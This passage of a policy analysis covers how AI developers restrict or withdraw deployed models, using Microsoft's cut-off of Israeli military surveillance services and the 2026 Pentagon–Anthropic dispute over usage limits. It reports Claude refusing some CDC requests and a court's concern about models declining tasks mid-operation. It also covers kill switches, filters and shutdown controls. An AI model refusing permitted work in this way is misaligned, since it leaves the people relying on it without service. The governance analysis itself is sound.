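Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review, with help from an outside firm, found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own cloud, so those limits don't explain why the review missed them. Institute for Human Rights and Business' *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) offers another explanation, that the best-informed employees were the least forthcoming with the reviewers. Some of Microsoft's engineers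 in Israel had served in Unit 8200. The Guardian reported that Microsoft had supplied Israeli military intelligence with an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, worth $10 million. That support should have given Microsoft leverage and knowledge, but headquarters couldn't use either if local staff kept quiet.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the ministry's stored content, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. These records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

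Microsoft disabled specified storage and AI services on 25 September, 50 days after the article appeared. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms.

By then, the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Israel/OPT* that it did so within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft therefore stopped supplying the surveillance project without making the unit delete anything. In its public account, Microsoft also does not mention demanding that the surveillance end.

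An Israeli security official said Microsoft's decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. The official was anonymous and had an obvious reason to play down the loss. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that Unit 8200 had lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis, which are harder to replace than storage. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* estimated that moving to a new provider could take months. But a senior officer had said more than two months earlier that the army was prepared for American companies to stop supplying it.

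Substitution did follow on a larger scale. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported estimates that defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in recent months. Those two companies reportedly can't cut Israel off for breaking their terms, so the customer ended up with suppliers that have less leverage than Microsoft had. This supports the claim that a worse supplier will step in. The argument that withdrawal at least delays the customer also has some support, since the move took months. There is no public evidence on whether Palestinians were under less surveillance in the meantime.

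The effect on industry norms is also uncertain. According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business, Microsoft was perhaps the first major American technology company to revoke the Israeli army's access to a product since the war began. Its decision set an example, but Israel's two other large cloud suppliers had apparently given up by contract the right to do the same.

Microsoft made more changes within its own company. The head of its Israeli business and several other managers left, and Microsoft France took over managing the subsidiary. Microsoft finished the inquiry on 4 June 2026 with its factual findings unchanged. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that investigators had examined whether local employees felt torn between the company and the military. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security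 contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, and closer scrutiny of how it manages employees' foreign security clearances. It already had an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns about misuse.

Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* describes a complaint by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties alleging that Microsoft's processing of the data facilitated war crimes. Campaigners were still calling on Microsoft to cut all ties with the Israeli military in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

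### Ending only the harmful part

Microsoft withdrew only partly. It kept supplying the ministry with software, cloud services and AI services, and continued its work on Israel's cybersecurity. A partial withdrawal can end a developer's contribution to a harm without cutting off people who rely on harmless services. It also preserves some leverage. Globes reported that the ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, when Microsoft could ask for better checks.

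Human Rights Watch and other organisations argued that this was not enough, and that Microsoft should suspend all business that contributes to serious abuses. Hossam Nasr, a campaigner whom Microsoft had fired, said the company had disabled only "a small subset of services" for one unit. The Associated Press asked how Microsoft would prevent the military from moving the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, but Microsoft did not answer.

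That question matters because it is hard to separate the uses of a general-purpose service. The Associated Press had reported that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. Microsoft's final summary still lists language translation among the AI services it provides to the ministry. Translation software can help cyber defenders read a warning or intelligence officers read a private message, and Microsoft has promised not to look at the content being translated.

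A partial withdrawal therefore works best if the developer can separate the harmful use from the rest, notice if it returns under another account, and make sure the remaining services don't support it. These conditions probably hold at the call centre, where the developer could look for new requests to rate employees' warmth or patience. If the harm is severe and the developer can't separate the uses or tell whether the harmful one has returned, it should withdraw everything that could plausibly support the abuse. It can make narrow exceptions for services that protect people, such as an ambulance system.

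A developer that hosts the model can also suspend the harmful use while it negotiates. This removes the main drawback of staying, which is that the harm would otherwise continue during the talks.

### Conditions for staying

A developer may have a good case for staying when it can't suspend the use, for example because the model runs on the customer's own servers or a sudden stop would endanger patients. But it has that case only if it stays under conditions that would let someone else tell when the case no longer holds.

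- *Written goals.* The customer should agree to specific changes. "Use AI responsibly" is too vague to fail. The call centre could agree to remove individual scores from supervisors' screens within 30 days, stop producing them within 60, and reverse any bonus cuts based on them.
- *A deadline.* If the customer misses it, the developer leaves unless someone outside the sales team approves an extension. The default matters because a company that has to make a fresh decision to leave can always postpone it.
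- *An outside check.* The reviewer should be able to speak to the people affected and see how the customer uses the system. Microsoft's first review shows the danger of relying on employees who are close to the customer. At the call centre, a union representative could confirm in an afternoon whether supervisors still receive the scores.
- *A published reason.* The developer should explain why it is staying, what it has asked for and when it will decide. If confidentiality prevents it from naming the customer, it can still describe the use and give the date. The scored employees would then know when to expect a change, and could complain if it didn't come.

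## What happens when a powerful customer rejects the developer's limits?

A customer may respond to a developer's pressure to change with stronger pressure of its own. In 2026 the US Defense Department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models because the company would not drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Both limits had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the start, so this is a case of a customer rejecting existing limits. It is the best-documented forced phase-out of a leading AI model.

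### How the Pentagon came to reject terms it had accepted

Much of the detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts before ruling largely for Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always contained the two limits. With those limits in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

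That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. This reversed the roles in the core case, because the customer had adopted a new rule that its existing arrangement with the developer broke.

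On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, the Pentagon would label the company a *supply chain risk*, a category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, it might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without limits. Together, the threats treated the same company as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

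Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Trump also threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic.

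### Vetoing an operation or declining a sale

The Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses (Fortune, 2026). It has a good argument, since elected governments rather than companies answer for wars, and soldiers who plan around a tool need to know that it will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had proposed that officials call it in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander who had to wait for the company's decision could reasonably call that a veto.

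Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage policy. The company also gave reasons for each limit. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and it believed that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law doesn't answer the objection to surveillance.

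In principle, both sides could have had what they wanted. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and the law blog Notice & Comment points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

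The Pentagon had been relying on a single model, according to Michael, who called this a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). This dependence made it harder for the two sides to part ways, because a sole supplier's refusal to sell can work much like a veto until the customer finds another supplier. The government's complaint was therefore partly about its own purchasing decisions.

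The limits were also weaker than the word "veto" suggests, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. It also could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if an agency had quietly broken them.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but didn't want to make the military prolong its dealings with an "unwanted vendor".

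The courts' later rulings disagreed about much more than timing.

| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | Defence procurement law, Section 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Danger to operations | No evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a deployed model | Restrictions built into Claude had already stopped some government tasks |
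| Reason for the designation | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon saw as essential |
| Chance to respond | None before the ban | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest it |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The Pentagon's case before Lin relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it. The government stopped defending the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic's future models.

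Lin did not believe that distrust was the real reason. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with uses in cybersecurity. Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against protected speech. Reuters reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

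The appeals court majority was more worried about refusals than about sabotage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. The argument about refusals is the more serious one, because a model that declines a task during an operation fails the people relying on it even if nobody at Anthropic intended that.

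The incident the government stressed before Lin was weak evidence of this danger. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Fear of unpredictable refusals is a reason to test every supplier's model and keep a fallback, but a poor reason to exclude only one supplier.

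The majority said the president and the defense secretary, not judges, should weigh such risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The government had separately appealed Lin's March order, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

### Seven months to replace Claude

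Claude was most deeply embedded in the Maven Smart System, which military analysts use to work through intelligence data. Maven grew out of the drone-video project that Google left in 2019, and the software company Palantir now runs it. Fine Day Radio reports that Palantir had to replace Claude with other models and rebuild parts of the software. Military developers also stood to lose AI agents they had customised to process large amounts of data.

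Contractors first had to find out where they were using Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software companies build on one another's products, so a buyer may not know which of its applications depend on Anthropic.

Hegseth's original six-month deadline of 27 August moved twice. A memo in early March set a 180-day limit that ran until 2 September, and an almost identical memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. On 9 July, its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice to remove Claude by 1 September. Some contractors had heard about the requirement earlier, but those that first learned of it from this notice had 54 days to comply.

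The March memo allowed for exemptions beyond six months. It also told officials to prioritize removing Claude from systems that support nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to Firstpost. Starting with those systems makes sense if the main danger is sabotage. But if the main danger is a gap in service, critical systems should switch only when a tested replacement is ready, which may make them the last to switch.

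Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that some users were stalling on the move away from Claude, while others prepared to return to it because they expected a settlement. That expectation was reasonable, since the two sides were still exchanging draft contracts in early March, but it also meant that users waited during part of the transition period.

On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier. Some use had therefore continued past the first two deadlines. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The phase-out took a little over seven months.

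It is harder to tell how well the replacements work. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's technology chief saw no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Both men had an interest in the move looking successful. In March an IT contractor had told Air Force Times that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers, though the models may have improved since.

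Some problems from switching models would not show up as outages. Users learn where a particular model tends to go wrong. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that people would at first trust the new system too much. They would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. In secret military work, outsiders might never learn of the resulting errors.

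### Keeping the service running during the dispute

Neither side wanted Claude to stop overnight. Anthropic had offered an orderly handover, and Hegseth insisted on continued service even as he called the company a security risk. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction. The government could reply that a sudden stop would have been riskier than six more months of use, but that argument is less convincing for a supplier it suspects of sabotage than for one it simply no longer wants.

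The technical arrangement protected operations more than either side's goodwill did. The models already in place could run without Anthropic's involvement, so the company could not have cut them off in anger. The Pentagon gained continuity, but Anthropic gave up any practical way to check whether its limits were being followed. A developer that hosts its own model can enforce its rules, but a military customer then has to trust it not to do so at a critical moment.

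Even a question can alarm a customer during an operation. Michael complained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive's concern was about ethics, the law or the model's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but the incident still appeared in the case against the company. Developers with such customers would do well to agree with them in advance on who may raise concerns, with whom, and what happens to the service while the two sides discuss them.

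### What the replacement suppliers accepted

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so it is the best guide to what a new supplier had to accept. OpenAI's deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

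A technical safeguard may block some requests that the customer has a legal right to make, while a contractual limit gives the supplier grounds to object or leave. Under a contract that follows the January order, the supplier has no such grounds if the use is lawful, and the government is usually the first to judge whether it is.

This supports the argument that a less restrictive supplier will step in. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented any surveillance or autonomous attack, because the operations are secret. The refusal did win support within the industry. Employees of Google and of OpenAI, which was replacing Anthropic, filed a brief on Anthropic's side in their personal capacities.

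### Retaliation as a cost of refusing

Anthropic stood to lose far more than a contract worth up to $200 million. It told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood in full. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons.

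The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her March order had by then suspended many of the measures. Supply to the rest of the government partly continued, and in September Anthropic extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies at $1 per user until the end of October (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026). But the risk to the company's private business remained. After the appeals court ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

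Retaliation also hurt customers outside the dispute. The Pentagon, whose uses were in dispute, got months to adapt, but the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude within days, and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to look for alternatives while it was disabling the service. The government gave agencies time according to how much it thought it needed Claude, apparently without anyone asking who else a sudden stop might hurt.

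A developer can't remove this risk, but it can prepare by not depending on one government for most of its income and by keeping a careful record. Amodei's polite emails and offers of help with the transition became evidence in Lin's court that his conduct in the negotiations was not the reason for the punishment. Keeping quiet in public might provoke less anger, but Lin's finding of retaliation depended on Anthropic having spoken out. A small company might not benefit from winning the same argument, since the ruling came almost six months after the lawsuit began.

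### Would a new limit have been harder to defend?

A developer that introduced these limits halfway through the contract would probably have been in a weaker position. The Pentagon was trying to change the terms, so Anthropic could refuse and still honor the contract. A developer adding a new limit would generally need the customer's agreement, because the published federal terms don't usually let it impose a new usage rule on an existing order. If the customer refused and the developer stopped the service anyway, it would be in breach.

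A developer that adopted new limits in the middle of a contract would also lack some of the best evidence Anthropic had. Lin doubted the Pentagon's explanation partly because Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials cleared and praised the company. The government told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral judgments, whatever the contract allowed. It had no evidence of any such plan, but a developer that had just announced a new moral judgment would find that fear harder to dispel.

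The customer would also have a stronger case. It might have built systems for a use that was allowed when it signed, so its complaint about disrupted operations would concern real plans.

Still, the age of the limits gave Anthropic only modest protection. The Pentagon designated it anyway, and the appeals court upheld the decision. A new limit may sometimes be easier to justify than an old one. If tests in the second year of a contract showed that a model often mistook civilians for soldiers, that finding would justify a limit better than a general worry recorded at signing.

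The best time to propose a new limit is often when the customer wants the next model. The Pentagon already has to test and approve each new Claude model, and it could keep using the old one under the old terms while it decided. This would temporarily exempt the old model from the limit, which is acceptable if the limit concerns a use that hasn't begun. If the deployed model is already choosing targets unreliably, the developer should warn the customer immediately and press it to stop that use, even at the risk of a breach-of-contract claim and retaliation.

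## How is a deployed model withdrawn in practice?

Anthropic could not have switched off Claude on the Pentagon's systems. A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off, but seldom needs to, because it can block one customer, one function or one kind of use and leave everything else running.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted these measures into five groups in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They were planning for catastrophes, such as a released model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. In its 2026 guidance, the OECD now advises companies to use almost the same list of measures against misuse in general.

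### From blocking a user to shutting down the model

The table lists the measures roughly in order of force. The speeds are estimates for a model on the developer's own servers.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it breaks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user | A known offender | Service for innocent people who share the offender's account | Minutes |
| By volume | Harm that depends on scale | Heavy but harmless use | Minutes |
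| By capability | A dangerous function | Legitimate products built on that function | Minutes to turn off a feature, weeks to build a good filter |
| By use | A forbidden purpose | Borderline uses that the developer misjudges | A day to announce, weeks or months to enforce |
| Suspension | All use, for a time | Every product that relies on the model | Minutes |
| Shutdown | All use, for good | The same products, with little chance of restoring them | Minutes to switch off, months to do well |

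*Limits by user* include blocklists, which shut out named customers, and allowlists, which let approved customers keep access when everyone else loses it. These limits work well against the call centre, which has its own account, but badly against the reseller's clients, because the developer sees only the reseller.

*Limits by volume* cap the number of requests, end users or applications. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on requests, and someone then uses the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the limit but exempts emergency services and energy firms it approved in advance. A cap suits this kind of harm because it needs thousands of messages, but it does little when a single answer is dangerous.

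*Limits by capability* restrict what the model can do for its users. The developer can filter answers, stop customers from training the model further, or prevent it from acting without human approval. It can also retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may keep the underlying ability. Filters are also hard to make precise. One that blocks the word "emotion" would miss a request to rate an employee's warmth, while a broader one might block the hospital's exhaustion check.

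*Limits by use* fit most new commitments best, because these usually forbid a particular purpose. But the developer has to know what its customers are doing. If it can't find out, it can offer a narrower model built for one job, such as transcribing meetings, which a reseller couldn't easily use to sell emotion scores.

*Suspension and shutdown* stop all use of the model. In another of the paper's scenarios, attackers use a leaked rival model to break through a company's filters. The company cuts off even its approved customers, because the attackers could hijack their accounts. It moves safety-critical customers first, to weaker systems or human operators.

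Switching off a deployed model is technically easy. OpenAI can stop the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either model when it was withdrawn, and they worry that companies will hesitate more as their models become embedded in other software.

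The developer should look for the measure that affects the fewest people outside the forbidden use, which isn't always the least forceful one. Turning off a popular feature can disrupt thousands of customers, while terminating one account may affect a single firm. The developer usually has time to compare measures in a core case but may not in an emergency, which is why *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends setting thresholds for action in advance and logging use continuously.

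The developer should also decide beforehand what would justify turning a suspended model back on. The OECD recommends strict criteria for reactivating a model that has proved capable of causing harm, including extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders. If no fix is good enough, the developer should retire the model.

### Who controls the switch

| Where the model runs | What the developer can do alone | What it needs from others |
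|---|---|---|
| The developer's servers | Block users, functions or the whole model | Business customers must identify their end users |
| A cloud reseller's platform | Change its terms and withhold new versions | The cloud company must block customers or remove the model |
| The customer's data centre | End updates and support | The customer must delete the model |
| A phone, laptop or machine | Issue an update that disables the model | The owner must connect the device and accept the update |
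| Anywhere, from downloaded weights | Take down its own download page | Everyone with a copy must delete it |

A developer that puts its model on a cloud platform should settle in the contract who can order a restriction and how quickly the cloud company must carry it out. Otherwise the developer may have to negotiate while the harm continues. O'Brien and colleagues advise particular care when a partner holds the model's weights.

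The developer can build an expiry date into a model that runs in a customer's data centre. The software might need a new licence key every month and stop without one. This restores some control, but a hospital could lose a safety check because somebody forgot to renew a key, and an army would be unlikely to accept the arrangement. A safer design would disable particular functions when the key lapses and leave critical ones running.

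Models on devices fall in between. An update may reach most phones within weeks, but some owners will refuse it and some devices will stay offline for months. If the model controls a machine, disabling it halfway through a movement could injure someone. The update should therefore disable the model only when the machine is idle or after putting the machine into a safe state.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

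Downloaded weights keep working whatever the developer does, and they don't transmit their location. Users also compress weights, merge them with other models or train them further, then share the results under new names. A search for the original file will miss these versions, and some will lack the original safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues left openly released models out of their scheme because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

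Developers can quickly lose control of a model once they release its weights. A team at Microsoft released the weights of the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and soon took them down, explaining that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already made copies and put them back online. The team was complying with a testing rule that existed before the release, but a developer acting on a new commitment would face the same problem.

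The developer can still make the old model less attractive by ending updates and support, although this mostly affects cooperative users. A careful company may be left with unfixed faults, while someone who uses the model to harass people may never notice.

The developer can *change the licence for later versions*. The old version normally keeps its old terms, and some common open-source licences are expressly irrevocable. The OECD acknowledges that licences are hard to enforce for fully downloadable systems. A stricter licence therefore works best when the next version is good enough that users want to switch.

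The developer can *ask hosts to remove copies*. Sites that offer downloads may agree, which at least reduces casual use. Asking cloud companies that run the model for paying customers is often more valuable, because many people who could download a large model can't afford the computers to run it.

Finally, the developer can *warn users*. A clinic, for example, needs to know which version is unsafe, for what purpose, and what to use instead. If the problem is that the model gives good instructions for making a weapon, the warning should not explain how to get those instructions.

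None of these measures comes close to a recall, so a developer considering a new limit should decide whether to adopt it before releasing weights that would violate it.

### When a deployed model needs stronger safeguards

New tests or a clever user may reveal that a deployed model is more dangerous than its developer believed. The leading companies' safety frameworks are much clearer about whether to release such a model than about whether to withdraw it.

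The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force before February 2026 set out what the company would do if it found that a model needed safeguards it could not implement immediately. Anthropic would first take interim measures, such as blocking some answers. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one. The company's first policy also committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

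Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since 8 July 2026, has no such rule. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains whether their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated officer decide how to respond to each report. The same officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, which is a good opportunity to catch conflicts with new commitments. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment in certain competitive situations, and says it would "strongly consider" a pause in others. It does not state what finding would make it withdraw a model already in use.

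Anthropic uses a version of the substitution argument, which is that if one careful developer pauses, the least careful ones may set the pace. This is a serious argument against stopping research, but a weaker one against withdrawing a single model, because the developer can keep its other models in service and continue its safety work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated deployments, including significant changes to how customers can use an existing model. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It is unclear from the main text whether the model stays available during the review. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still applying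 the existing framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, contains a more promising idea. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them might no longer hold. These conditions could serve as triggers for restricting or withdrawing the model. The section on incidents commits OpenAI to investigating and containing them, but doesn't connect incidents to these conditions.

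Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, allows the company to update a model's safeguards after release if monitoring shows the need, but it sets no deadline for withdrawing a model.

All three companies made a firmer promise when they signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, a developer whose model's risks are no longer acceptable must take appropriate measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. The developer judges which risks are acceptable, at least at first.

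### What European regulators can order

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, whatever the provider has promised. The Commission may first open a dialogue, in which the provider can offer binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

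National authorities have similar powers over AI systems, meaning products such as the call centre's scoring software. If an authority investigates a risky system and finds that it breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system. The authority sets the deadline, up to a maximum of 15 working days.

For AI systems, *withdrawal* means preventing further supply, while *recall* means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. Withdrawing the reseller's software would stop new sales, but existing clients could keep using it to score their staff unless it was also recalled. Once weights have been downloaded, a regulator can effectively order only a withdrawal, because an order to the developer won't delete other people's copies.

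A hospital may also need more than three weeks to test a replacement. A developer can protect patients better by planning the shutdown before a regulator becomes involved than by waiting for an order.

### A shutdown sequence for the reseller

In a hypothetical case, 400 firms use the reseller's office software, which runs on the developer's servers. The developer wants to end employee scoring within 90 days but keep the transcription service. The order in which it takes the steps to do this matters.

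1. *Inventory, days 1 to 10.* The reseller stops offering emotion scores to new clients. It lists every product, access key, stored instruction and overnight job that uses them. The developer compares this list with its own records. If the reseller names three keys and the developer sees requests from five, the list is incomplete.
2. *Tracing end users, days 5 to 25.* The reseller asks each firm how it uses the scores and what would happen on the first day without them. Of the 340 that reply, 310 only transcribe meetings, 29 score their staff, and one is a clinic that uses the scores to spot exhausted nurses. The reseller shouldn't assume that the other 60 are harmless. It can see which of them opened the scores last month, and telephone those.
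3. *Testing the replacement, days 10 to 45.* Most firms need only the same software without the scores. The reseller tries this version with a few volunteers, because removing one column can break a report that expects it. The clinic needs a new exhaustion check, which it runs alongside the old one.
4. *Restriction, days 14 to 30.* The reseller hides individual scores from supervisors on day 14 and stops producing them on day 30. The 29 firms that score their staff don't get extra time because the clinic needs it.
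5. *Closure, day 60.* The developer blocks scoring on its own servers, so that the closure no longer depends on the reseller's software. The clinic keeps its check under a separate key until the replacement passes its tests or a manual check is ready, with day 90 as the target.
6. *Return and deletion, days 60 to 90.* Firms get their transcripts. The scores are more difficult, because deleting them immediately would prevent further misuse but could also destroy evidence that an employee needs to challenge a lost bonus. The reseller could lock them away for a year, release them only to the employee concerned, and then delete them. The developer deletes its own copies, including any version of the model trained on the recordings.
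7. *Confirmation, day 90 and a month later.* The developer sends test requests to check that the block works. It also looks for the old requests in new wording or under new keys.

All 400 firms keep their transcription service, which they would have lost if the developer had simply ended the reseller's contract.

### How a hurried switch creates new risk

A developer or customer in a hurry is likely to cut the testing short, because a new model often appears to work straight away and its errors may go unnoticed. Suppose the clinic's old model rates exhaustion from 0 to 100, and the clinic sends home anyone who scores above 70. The new model uses the same scale but scores people about 15 points lower. A nurse who would have scored 80 now scores 65 and starts a night shift. The software reports no fault, and managers may be pleased that fewer nurses are going home.

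The clinic would see the difference if it ran both models on the same nurses for two weeks. It might then only need to lower its cut-off to 55. It can make that comparison only while the old model is available, so the developer shouldn't remove the old model on the day the new one arrives.

The replacement can also bring new dangers. It may be better at using other software, and so do more damage when it misunderstands an instruction. Filters designed for the old model may miss the new one's mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues warn that even small updates can introduce risk if the developer skips its usual assessment. Going back to an older version isn't always safe, since it may have the same flaw.

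Sometimes the old model is too dangerous to keep running while customers test another. The clinic should then fall back on a manual check. This would be slower and miss some cases, but the staff would know they had to look for exhaustion themselves.

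## How can outsiders tell whether a wind-down is real?

A developer can check its own servers to see whether a customer's emotion scoring has stopped. The employees who were scored, and the journalists and campaigners following the case, usually have only the company's announcement, which can be accurate even if much of the harmful use continues.

### How an exit can fall short

A customer may still get the model by another route after the developer closes its account. A call centre, for example, could buy the same model through a reseller or from the developer's foreign affiliate. Google's exit from Project Maven was partial in this way, since its successor did some of the work on Google's cloud. Mind the Gap, a project that catalogues how companies avoid responsibility for abuses, describes firms that sell or close a subsidiary and then claim to have fixed "their" problem. Closing the subsidiary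 can also leave victims with nobody to complain to.

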